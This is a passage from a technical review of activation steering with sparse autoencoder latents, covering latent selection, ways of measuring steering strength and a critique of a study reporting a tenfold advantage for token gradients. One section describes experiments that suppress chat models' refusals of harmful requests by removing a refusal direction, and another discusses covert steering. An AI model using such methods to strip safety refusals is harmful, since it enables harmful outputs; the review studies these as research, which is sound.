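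Two latents from Gemma-2-2B illustrate the extremes. The first, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. Steering with it moderately had no obvious effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its listed tokens are forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

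The rare latents with high scores on both measures were less useful than hoped because they tended to produce words that go with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

### Does filtering by output score help?

The first test of the output score counted how many of a latent's 20 listed tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the latents, raised the average by around 0.4. Removing latents at random made no real difference. Part of the gain came from the filter favouring later layers, but filtering also helped among later-layer latents alone. But the test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

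AxBench provides a more independent test. A language model gives each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. Arad and colleagues used latents from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| SAE steering on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
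|---|---|---|
| Scores published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports that filtering improved steering two- to threefold, but this compares its filtered scores with the published ones. Its own unfiltered scores were already much higher than the published ones, perhaps because the sampled instructions were different or because the grading is unstable. Comparing the filtered scores with those unfiltered scores is fairer, since only the filter differs. On that comparison, filtering improved steering by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

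Filtering also leaves some concepts without a latent. Removing a concept's only latent because its output score is low raises the average score but does not help a researcher who needs that concept. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore tracks how the average score changes with the share of concepts retained. It compares the output-score filter with a language model that judges each latent from two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of what steering with it does. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the language model's selection scored 30.5% above the output-score filter and 23.2% above no filter, which implies that the output-score filter scored about 6% below no filter. The benefit that Arad and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to other models, layers or ways of measuring it.

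### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering on 100 latents from each SAE, grading the steered text as AxBench does. They used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to score the result.

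They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of this association may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, tau was 0.54, but among those with about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative. Within groups of SAEs matched for sparsity, tau averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The study ranks whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the most interpretable latents *within* an SAE steer better or worse than the rest.

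Wang and colleagues then tried a different way of selecting latents, which they call Δ Token Confidence. In the version they preferred, it compares the probability of the model's most likely next token before and after steering:

ΔC = log p_max(before) − log p_max(after)

If steering raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. A latent that makes the model less certain has a positive ΔC. The researchers looked for latents with large values of either sign. Unlike the output score, ΔC does not need a list of expected tokens, so it can pick up effects that the logit lens misses. But it does not show whether the change is related to the concept, and a latent that merely disrupts the model could also have a large ΔC.

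| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Dividing the new method's scores in the table by the output score's gives an average improvement of about 30%. The new method won in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design and lost badly in one of the other three (0.143 against 0.389). The researchers also tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than a user would get on new concepts.

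Among the selected latents, the correlation (tau) between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. An interpretability score is therefore little help in choosing an SAE for steering once latents are selected by their effect on the output.

### Training SAEs with gradients

Filtering discards weak latents after training. An alternative is to train the SAE so that it learns fewer of them, which Olmo and colleagues attempted in 2024 with gradient SAEs, or g-SAEs. Where a TopK SAE keeps the k latents with the highest values z_i, a g-SAE keeps the k latents with the highest values of

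z_i + β z_i |d_i · ∇L|

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. (The loss depends on the token that actually comes next in the training text, so this is a close relative of the token gradient.) The second term estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off, and β sets how much this counts. The training loss is still reconstruction error, but only selected latents take part in the reconstruction and learn from it. Over time, this favours directions that influence the output.

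The researchers tested the latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using the logit lens to find the tokens each latent should promote. On average, steering with g-SAE directions added over five times as much probability to those tokens as steering with ordinary TopK directions of the same length, and affected other tokens less. The strongest latents of the two SAEs were about equally strong, but the g-SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents had no effect on their tokens. Three people who rated latents without knowing which SAE they came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

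This evidence is early, comes from a small model, and concerns single tokens. Olmo and colleagues left open whether the advantage extends to topics or behaviour. Using a g-SAE also requires a gradient for every activation it encodes. A local gradient may also be a poor guide to the effect of large steps.

Including output effects in the training loss does not guarantee strong steering vectors either. End-to-end SAEs, another design from 2024, are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities after reconstruction. Olmo and colleagues note that the latents of end-to-end SAEs appear less influential than those of standard SAEs. One hypothesis is that end-to-end SAEs preserve the output by using parts of activation space that the model does not normally enter.

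### Building a vector for a latent's effect

In the same year, Chalnev and colleagues kept the SAE as it was and changed the steering vector. In their method, SAE-targeted steering, they use a latent to describe the text they want the model to write, then look for a vector that leads to such text. This vector need not be the latent's decoder direction.

They first steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different vectors, all decoder directions from a larger SAE, and had it generate text with each. They ran the text back through the unsteered model and recorded how much more active each latent was than in ordinary output. For the month latent above, this is how the digits of years showed up. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the changes from the steering vector x:

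ŷ = xM + b

Each column of M belongs to one latent. Column M_j is the direction that raises the predicted activity of latent j the most for its length, so it is a kind of gradient. It differs from a token gradient because it concerns a latent in generated text rather than the next token's logit, and because it comes from full-sized steering steps rather than infinitesimal ones. The steering vector for latent j is

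s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length 1. The second term removes a direction associated with changes that occur whatever vector one adds.

The steering strength used during data collection also affects the fitted M_j. The researchers scaled each vector to raise the model's loss by 0.5. Vectors that disrupt the model therefore received small coefficients and produced small measured effects, which pushes M_j away from them.

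They tested the method on nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger. The model continued the words "I think" 256 times for each topic and strength, and another language model graded how well the text matched the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two grades, each scaled between 0 and 1. With the best strength for each method, targeted steering averaged 0.360 and plain decoder directions averaged 0.129. The largest difference was for London, where the scores were 0.538 and 0.006. For praise, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.284 and 0.265.

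The lead was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where the averages were 0.338 and 0.218. Plain decoder directions also did slightly better on one of the nine topics, which was expressing a wish to die.

Chalnev and colleagues also tried solving for a vector that would raise the target latent and leave all the others unchanged. The resulting vectors averaged only 0.120 on the smaller model, no better than plain decoder directions.

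Researchers can build a targeted vector only for a latent whose effects they have measured. For other latents, they computed a single rotation that turns decoder directions toward the corresponding columns of M, and again subtracted the common term. The resulting vectors scored an average of 0.312 on Gemma-2-2B, more than twice the score of the original decoder directions. Part of the mismatch between the directions that rebuild a concept and those that produce it may therefore be systematic across latents, though subtracting the common term could account for some of the gain.

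## When is one intervention stronger than another?

In steering, the coefficient sets the length of the added vector, the vector shifts the logits, the logits determine the probabilities, and the model samples text from those probabilities. Researchers measure strength at each of these steps, and two interventions can be similar in strength by one measure and very different by another.

### The coefficient and the length of the vector

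Only the product αv affects the model, but *RealControlBench* (2026) treats the direction v and the dose α separately because estimating a direction and setting a dose can fail in different ways.

Even if every steering vector has length 1, the same coefficient can be large relative to the activations in one model and tiny in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that the average length of an activation at the steered layer is about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A coefficient of 10 therefore adds a vector about 29% as long as the average activation in the Llama model, but 0.6% as long in the Qwen model.

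A better measure is the relative length, ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖, which can vary within a conversation even when the coefficient is fixed. The Qwen activations had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the model's completions, so a coefficient of 1,000 gave a relative length of 63% in the prompt and 119% in the completions.

### The target token

The relative length describes the push but not its effect. The most direct measure of effect is the change in the target token's logit or probability. If the logit rises by Δz and the other logits stay fixed, the probability goes from p to

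p′ = p e^Δz / (1 − p + p e^Δz)

In the earlier example, a token starts at a probability of 0.01. A logit shift of 2.0 raises it to about 0.069, a gain of about 0.059, while a shift of 0.2 raises it to about 0.012, a gain of about 0.0022. The tenfold gap in logits becomes a 27-fold gap in probability gained. This ratio depends on the starting probability, and for a token that starts at 0.5, the same two shifts add about 0.38 and 0.05, a gap of less than eightfold.

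Relative change, the gain divided by the starting probability, exaggerates effects on rare tokens. A logit shift of 2.0 takes a token from one in a million to about seven in a million, an increase of 639%, but the model will still almost never write it. The same shift takes a token from 0.5 to 0.88, an increase of only 76%, although this token gains about 60,000 times as much probability. It helps to report the starting probability or the absolute change, as Gong and colleagues do in examples such as a rise of 0.025 for "Berlin".

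### The whole output distribution

A target token's probability says nothing about what happened to the other tokens. KL divergence compares the full distributions before and after steering, p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_j log(p_j / q_j)

For small steps, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit shifts across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It therefore grows with the square of the coefficient when the coefficient is small, and a tenfold gap in logit shifts becomes roughly a hundredfold gap in KL. The KL gap in the example above is even larger because a shift of 2.0 is not small. *FishBack* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for the KL divergence of small steps.

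| Measure, for a token that starts at 0.01 | Logit shift of 2.0 | Logit shift of 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in log-probability | 1.94 | 0.198 | 9.8 |
| Probability gained | 0.0594 | 0.0022 | 27 |
| KL divergence | 0.0419 | 0.00021 | 198 |

All three ratios describe the same pair of interventions, so "ten times stronger" has no clear meaning until one knows the measure.

KL divergence also has no sign, so a vector that makes the model write nonsense can have a larger KL divergence than one that makes it write about the chosen topic. *FishBack* therefore computes a separate off-target KL divergence, which leaves out the concept's tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, and compares them before and after steering. In the invented example, this is zero for both shifts, because the other tokens keep their proportions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder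 Steering Side Effects* (2026) instead divides the KL divergence by the size of the effect, which penalises a latent that changes the output a lot relative to its effect.

A third way to compare distributions is to add up the absolute changes in probability over all tokens, as in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). That paper discards latents whose total is below 0.01. In the example, a logit shift of 0.2 gives a total of 0.0044, so a latent with this effect would be discarded. The paper then tries steering coefficients up to 20. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 never responded within this range. Some of these might respond to a larger coefficient, so a study that tested a wider range could classify them as weak rather than inert.

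### Generated text

Most users care about what the model writes. The usual test is to sample text and have a second language model judge whether the concept is present. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength.

Sampling can hide real changes in probability. In 32 draws of the next token, a token with a probability of 0.01 appears 0.3 times on average. After the logit shift of 0.2 it appears 0.4 times, and after the shift of 2.0 it appears 2.2 times. The smaller shift would be very hard to detect in such a test. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain why a concept's frequency in sampled text can look constant while its probability changes.

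Their theory also predicts that, in the simplified model where a concept is a set of tokens, the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. It rises throughout, even though the probabilities of most individual tokens peak and then fall, because the tokens whose probabilities keep rising more than make up for the others. Changing α has a much larger effect in the middle of the curve than near either end, so the ratio between two methods' scores depends on where on the curve one compares them.

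The judge's scores for real models mostly followed this shape. Exceptions included cases where a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text broke down. A high concept score is of little use if the text is unreadable, and strong expression of the concept often conflicts with readability. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steers a model toward seven kinds of question, stronger steering produced more questions of the intended kind but lowered the score for fluency and format.

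### How sensitive models are to different directions

Vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the output. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the most responsive directions tested had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones, measured by KL divergence.

In one experiment, researchers rotated activations at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect, but beyond a certain angle the response grew quickly. Researchers call the initial flat region an activation plateau. Because of it, a direction that works well at high strength can appear ineffective at low strength.

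The researchers also asked whether the model treats candidate features differently from mixtures of them. They first scaled each direction by its own sensitivity, so that a push of size 1 along either of two directions was just enough to leave the plateau. They then pushed along mixtures of the two and fitted the curve

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

where x and y are the amounts of each direction needed. If p is 2, the curve is a circle and mixtures work as well as single directions. If p is larger, a mixture needs a longer push.

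The average p was 2.42 for differences in means, 2.28 for SAE decoder directions and 2.21 for MELBO vectors. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control, including random directions. For an even mixture of two SAE directions, 2.28 means a push about 4% longer, so the model is only slightly more sensitive to these directions than to a mixture of them. The SAE result covers only the 33 most active latents of one SAE on Gemma-2-9B, but the result for differences in means held in all six models tested.

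Whether SAE directions count as strong also depends on the random baseline. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of equal length to about 2 million activations in the middle of GPT-2 small. SAE directions changed the output more than random directions drawn uniformly from all directions in the space. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so they also tested a second baseline, the difference between two random activations drawn to vary in the same way as real ones. Compared with this baseline, SAE directions were sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker. SAEs with fewer active latents per token had stronger directions.

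The same study found a flaw in earlier comparisons, which moved the activation toward another activation. Such a move also subtracts part of the original activation, and this subtraction has a strong effect of its own. In those comparisons, moving toward a real activation seemed to change the output more than moving toward a random one with the same pattern of variation. When Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the activation along the difference between two other activations, real and random directions had nearly the same effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found the model more sensitive to moves toward activations built from SAE latents than to moves toward random ones, but it used the earlier kind of comparison.

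### What to hold equal

A fair comparison has to hold something equal, and the choice determines what the result means.

Comparing vectors of equal length shows which direction has more effect at that length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales a random direction and another task's steering vector to the length of the vector it studies. But that length was chosen because the studied vector worked well at it, and another direction might work best at a different length.

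When interventions change the output by the same amount, comparing them shows how well each method directs that change. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) makes this comparison in a simple grid-world task, where every intervention has a KL divergence of 0.1.

One way to compare two methods is to measure how much of the desired behaviour each produces for the same damage to fluency. Chalnev and colleagues did something similar when they scaled every vector to raise the model's loss by 0.5. The result depends on how one measures damage. In an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering raised cross-entropy at high coefficients without making the responses longer, so measuring only response length would have missed the damage.

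Another way to compare two methods is to adjust them until their effects are equal, then compare their side effects, such as lost accuracy on mathematics problems. This is often the most useful comparison for someone who needs a certain behaviour, but it is impossible if one method never reaches the required effect.

### Choosing the coefficient

Each method also needs its own coefficient, since a single shared value would favour whichever method happens to work best at that value. Researchers therefore try several coefficients for each method and keep the best. If they choose the coefficient and report the score on the same data, the score is partly due to luck.

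The problem is worst when the best coefficient is chosen separately for each test sentence. Suppose a vector has no effect, and 20% of the outputs pass the judge by chance at any coefficient. The table shows the expected score on 100 sentences, assuming that chance passes at different coefficients are independent.

| Settings tried | One setting for all sentences | Best setting for each sentence |
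|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | about 25% | 67% |
| 20 | about 28% | 99% |

Choosing the best setting separately for each sentence inflates the score more than choosing one setting for all sentences, where good and bad luck on different sentences largely cancel. With a separate choice for each sentence, a method with five coefficients and four candidate latents has 20 chances to get a lucky result, so it would beat an equally useless method with five coefficients and one vector. In practice, different coefficients give related outputs, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove the advantage of having more candidates.

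The best coefficient may differ between prompts, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts. A method can fairly use a different coefficient for each prompt if it chooses the coefficient from the prompt alone, before anyone scores the output.

Several studies keep the best result for each concept or latent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores 1,000 latents from 0 to 100, where 50 means no change toward the concept. It keeps each latent's highest score among the strengths tried, so even latents with no effect could average above 50. The paper uses the same search for every SAE, which makes its comparison of SAEs more reliable than the scores themselves.

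The standard remedy is to choose the coefficient on one set of examples and report the score on another. *LocUS* (2026) does this, choosing one coefficient for each method, model and task. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) also fixes its coefficients before testing, but its test questions overlap slightly with the tuning questions.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared steering vectors built from different kinds of text. They first reported the best score over many layers and strengths, and for SAEs they also kept the best of several candidate latents. They then repeated their main comparison with settings chosen on separate questions. Vectors built from activations just before an answer still beat vectors averaged over finished answers by 20 to 41 percentage points, so selecting the best settings had not created that difference. This check does not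 measure how much the extra candidates helped the SAEs.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering coefficient α in two steps. The first is to find the largest α that doesn't make the output visibly degenerate, for example by ceasing to depend on the prompt. The second is to search below that value for the α that makes the concept most present in the output while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set threshold.

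### A matched test of SAE steering

Luo, Liang and Xuan (July 2026) showed in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* how much the choice of matching can matter. They tried to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. One method used the difference in means between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. The other switched off the 50 to 3,200 SAE latents whose decoder directions were most similar to that difference. They counted an output as a success only if it was coherent and an automated judge labelled it unsafe.

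On Gemma-2-9B, the two methods were first matched by success rate to within 1.5 percentage points. Their side effects did not clearly favour either method. The SAE method kept slightly more accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics at the lower of two strengths, but less at the higher one.

They then matched the methods by the relative size of the change to the activations. The SAE method looked clearly better, with a success rate 7 to 10 points higher. But it acted only at layer 20, while the difference in means spread the same total change across every layer. When they applied the difference in means at layer 20 alone, it became the better method. It was still at least as good as the SAE method when they restricted it to the part that the selected decoder directions could represent.

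| SAE success rate minus the alternative's, in percentage points | Relative change of about 0.15 | About 0.20 | About 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, all layers | +9.4 | +10.4 | +6.6 |
| Difference in means, layer 20 | −3.4 | −5.8 | −28.6 |
| Restricted difference in means, layer 20 | −0.6 | −3.7 | −20.4 |

Only the −0.6 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The SAE method also did worse than both layer-20 alternatives at all three sizes of change according to a second judge, which checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request. The SAE method did far better than the all-layer alternative on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but Luo and colleagues did not run the layer-matched comparison on those models. The result on Gemma-2-9B suggests that at least part of that lead could come from the mismatch in layers.

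The other controls revealed further errors. Switching off 3,200 latents left only 31% of the outputs coherent, and a human reader found that all 30 sampled outputs labelled unsafe and incoherent were degenerate text. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, switching off 1,600 latents gave a success rate of 48% according to the first judge but 0.8% according to the second. Switching off 1,600 *random* latents on Gemma-2-9B barely affected refusals but cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 70% to 38%, so an intervention can do harm even when it has little effect on its target.

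A final experiment steered Gemma-2-9B to refuse more instead of less. The SAE method was stronger, as measured by the relative change needed to bring harmful answers down to 30%: about 0.24, compared with about 0.30 for the difference in means. But it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 19 points, while the difference in means lowered it by 3.

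## How was the tenfold advantage of token gradients measured?

The tenfold figure comes from a study by Gong and colleagues that was mainly about whether someone could steer a model covertly, by pushing along the direction of a concept that seems unrelated to the intended output but overlaps with it in activation space. They tried this with SAE decoder directions and then with token gradients, which seemed to work much better.

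The study first appeared in May 2025 as *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* (Gong, Lai and Song, 2025). (A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.) A revised version, with James Evans as a fourth author, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Signal in the Noise*. The first version had no tenfold figure. It claimed that gradients worked better than SAE directions in GPT-2-Small and, in its discussion, that they were more effective in general. The revised version reports a roughly tenfold advantage in both GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M.

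### Targets, neighbours and prompts

The researchers used existing SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public library of them. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, or 64 for every dimension of Pythia-70M's activations. The SAEs cover several parts of every layer, and the published effects are averages over all of them.

In the revised version, the researchers chose 180 target latents in one model and 480 in the other. For each target, they picked interfering latents, whose decoder directions overlap with the target's, from five bands of cosine similarity: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.4 to 1. They also had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent, and used the descriptions to exclude interfering latents too close in meaning to the target. A latent for surnames could therefore be paired with a target latent for places.

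The first version drew its targets from groups of overlapping latents. Few latents have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.4, so these targets were not typical of the dictionary as a whole. The first version is also inconsistent about the number of targets. One passage gives 450 for GPT-2-Small and 1,200 for Pythia-70M, and another reverses the two numbers.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote three prompts for every token in the vocabulary, each an unfinished sentence that the token could complete. One prompt for "London" was "After a long flight, we finally arrived in". The researchers tested each target latent on the three prompts for the token that activates it most. Steering is fairly easy in this setting because the target token already fits the prompt.

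They then steered with a vector from the interfering latent, using coefficients between -20 and 20. In one experiment the vector was the latent's decoder direction, rescaled to length 1. In the other it was a token gradient, computed from texts that activate the latent. For comparison, they also steered with the target's own vector and with random vectors of the same kind.

### What the two metrics count

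The revised comparison uses two metrics, which both compare the set O of the model's ten most likely next tokens with a set T of target tokens. Gong and colleagues build T by taking the token that most activates the target latent and finding the vocabulary tokens with the most similar embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens).

The first metric is weighted cosine similarity:

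c = Σ p_t s_t, summed over the tokens t in O

Here p_t is the token's probability and s_t is the highest cosine similarity between its embedding and that of any token in T. The second metric, weighted overlap, is simply the total probability of the top-ten tokens that belong to T:

w = Σ p_t, summed over the tokens t in both O and T

Neither metric is the target token's logit, and both can change for reasons that have little to do with the target. Suppose the top ten tokens have a total probability of 0.5 and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the target set, so c is 0.15. If steering makes the model more confident and raises the total to 0.8, c rises to 0.24, even though the ten tokens are no more similar to the target set. Weighted overlap jumps when a target token enters the top ten. If the token's probability rises from 0.009, just outside the top ten, to 0.011, just inside, w increases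 by 0.011 rather than 0.002.

Embedding similarity is also a loose measure of meaning. One published example steers GPT-2-Small toward a latent for expressions of sadness, using the decoder direction of a latent for positive or negative outcomes. On the prompt "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly", steering raised "grateful" by 0.051 and "blessed" by 0.028, while "bad" and "guilty" dropped out of the top ten. All four words describe feelings or judgements, but the sentence became less sad.

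The metrics also score a direction by whether it produces the token that *activates* the target latent, which is not always the token that the latent promotes. For example, steering with Chalnev and colleagues' month latent makes the model write the digits of years, but it would score well only if the model wrote more months. So a decoder direction can have a strong and sensible effect on the output and still score close to zero.

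The first version measured effects as differences, such as c after steering minus c before. The revised version reports relative changes, so its averages depend heavily on the sentences where the target tokens were least likely before steering. If no target token is in the top ten before steering, w is zero and the relative change is undefined, so the result also depends on how one treats those sentences.

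The published examples do not show a tenfold gap in absolute terms. In Pythia-70M, the largest gain was 0.025 in the SAE example ("Berlin") and 0.030 in the gradient example ("Donald", in a sentence about an election). In GPT-2-Small, it was 0.051 for the SAE direction and 0.005 for the gradient ("Tokyo"). These few hand-picked cases use different prompts and targets, so they are weak evidence about the averages.

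### Which gradient did the researchers use?

The study describes its gradient inconsistently. According to the main text, the researchers differentiated a token with respect to the neurons in a layer. A token is not a number, so this most naturally means that they differentiated the token's logit or log-probability, which would give a token gradient in the sense used so far. The first version's overview reverses the order, describing gradients of the neurons with respect to the token.

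An appendix gives a formula for something else. Let e be the input embedding of a token in the text, a its activation at layer ℓ, and q a fixed vector. The formula differentiates the dot product of a and q with respect to e:

g = ∂(a · q)/∂e = Kᵀq

Here K is the Jacobian from the token's embedding to its activation at layer ℓ. The result is the change to the *input* that most increases the activation along q. It depends on the layers before ℓ and not on the model's output, unlike a logit gradient at layer ℓ, which depends on the layers after it.

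It is also unclear what q is in the formula, because the appendix describes it only as a projection vector. If q were the interfering latent's encoder or decoder vector, the gradient would depend on the SAE. But the researchers say that gradients need no SAE and are independent of the overlaps it defines.

| Possible meaning of "token gradient" | What it guarantees for a small step |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the token's logit with respect to the layer's activation | Raises that token's logit |
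| Gradient of the token's prediction loss with respect to the layer's activation | Lowers that token's probability, unless the coefficient is negative |
| Gradient of a · q with respect to the input embedding (the appendix formula) | Raises the activation along q if added to the embedding, with no guarantee about the output |

The sign matters because the revised version lists only positive coefficients for the gradient experiment, from 0.5 to 20. If the software computed the gradient of the loss, as it usually does in training, the researchers would have had to reverse its sign first.

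A vector from the third row has as many entries as an activation, so one can add it at layer ℓ, but the guarantee in the table doesn't cover that. The first version moves a steering vector from one layer to another by multiplying it by a Jacobian built from the linear parts of the layers in between. If the researchers did this, and if that Jacobian were close to K, the vector at layer ℓ would be roughly KKᵀq. Its dot product with q is the squared length of Kᵀq, which is never negative, so adding the vector would raise the activation along q at that layer. The effect on the output would still depend on what later layers do with q.

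The length of the combined gradient is also unclear. The formula rescales each gradient to length 1, but the researchers then combine gradients from three of the roughly 50 texts available per latent. Adding three identical unit vectors gives a vector of length 3, while averaging three dissimilar ones gives a vector shorter than 1. Unless they rescaled the combined vector, the same coefficient adds vectors of different lengths in the two experiments.

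The code would settle most of this. Gong and colleagues refer to a public GitHub repository, but it does not turn up in searches.

### Why steepest ascent does not explain the result

The first-order argument would not predict the tenfold gap even if the vectors were ordinary logit gradients. The argument is that, among small steps of equal length, a step along a token's own gradient raises that token's logit the most. But Gong and colleagues steered toward the target with the gradient of a different token, the one that most activates the interfering latent.

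The effect of a small step along that gradient on the target's logit depends on the cosine similarity between the two tokens' gradients, which could be small or even negative. The five bands measure the overlap between decoder directions, not this similarity.

On this account, the target's own gradient should have been the strongest vector, since its cosine is 1, but in the revised results it worked less well than the gradients of interfering tokens. There are several possible reasons. The researchers computed the gradients on texts that activate a latent and applied them to different sentences, where the target's gradient may point in a different direction. Coefficients up to 20 may be too large for the first-order formula to be accurate. The metrics also track a set of similar tokens rather than a single logit. And if the vectors came from the appendix formula, there was no reason to expect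 the target's own gradient to work best.

A rule for discarding results may also have contributed. In the first version's experiment with decoder directions, the researchers dropped a result if the steered output was closer to the interfering latent's tokens than to the target's. This removes cases where the vector mainly promoted its own concept. It removes nothing when the vector comes from the target itself, so those averages include every failure. The researchers do not mention the rule when describing the gradient experiment, though it may have applied there too.

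Another result from the first version is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on interference. With decoder directions, latents that overlapped more with the target had stronger effects on it. With gradients in Pythia-70M, the effect depended much less on overlap. The researchers suggest that gradients do not depend on overlaps defined by the SAE, and that SAE features may be somewhat arbitrary. But if overlap hardly matters, the gradients may have a less specific effect, such as disturbing the model's predictions in general.

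There is some evidence against this. The researchers compared interfering latents with a random baseline in one layer of Pythia-70M, using descriptions from two language models to exclude latents related to the target. Strongly interfering latents moved the output toward the target far more than the baseline did, with both sets of descriptions and both kinds of vector. So the gradients probably carry some information about the target, at least in that layer. However, the researchers compared token gradients with random token gradients, and SAE directions with random SAE directions. Measuring how much of the tenfold gap is specific to the target would also require comparing the two baselines with each other.

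### How keeping the best coefficient can widen the gap

The researchers tried a range of coefficients on each sentence and kept the one that gave the greatest improvement. Choosing the best setting separately for each sentence inflates scores, especially for vectors that disturb the output more.

Suppose a vector has no systematic effect on the target, so that each coefficient changes the metric by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the changes at the 16 coefficients used in the revised gradient experiment were independent, the largest would average about 1.77σ. A second vector that also had no systematic effect, but disturbed the predictions ten times as much, would have ten times the σ and would therefore score ten times as high. In practice, changes at neighbouring coefficients are correlated, which makes the average largest change smaller, but it would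 still be proportional to σ.

Random vectors of the same kind go through the same selection, so they are a reasonable control within each experiment, but they do not correct the comparison between gradients and SAE directions. In the revised version, the two experiments also used different samples of latents and different sets of coefficients. The first version tested both kinds of vector on the same targets and interfering latents.

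The limit of 20 may also matter, because activations differ so much in length that a push of 20 can be large in one part of a model and small in another. The first version suggests that SAE steering was weaker in GPT-2-Small because that model has more layers, which might dilute the effect of a change. Another possible explanation is that many decoder directions needed a longer push than the experiment allowed.

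### What happened when the researchers removed weak SAE directions

The SAE average included many directions that had almost no effect. In another test, Gong and colleagues first steered toward each target with its own decoder direction and kept only the targets for which the metrics improved by more than a threshold of roughly 0.05 to 0.1. They then repeated the experiment with interfering latents for those targets. The average effect of SAE steering rose about 5-fold in Pythia-70M and 100-fold in GPT-2-Small.

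The gain in Pythia-70M is about half the size of the tenfold gap, and the gain in GPT-2-Small is about ten times the size of that gap. The ratios in the table are one reported figure divided by the other, with both taken at face value.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of gradients over unfiltered SAE directions | about 10 | about 10 |
| Gain from filtering the SAE targets | about 5 | about 100 |
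| Implied ratio of unfiltered gradients to filtered SAE directions | about 2 | about 0.1 |

On these numbers, filtered SAE directions in GPT-2-Small would be ten times stronger than gradients. That comparison is no fairer than the original one, because the gradient experiment had no such filter. The filter removes whole targets, and some targets may be hard to reach with any vector, for example because the model almost never writes their tokens. Dropping those would probably raise the gradient scores too. A fair test would filter the targets using one set of sentences, then score both kinds of vector on the remaining targets using different sentences.

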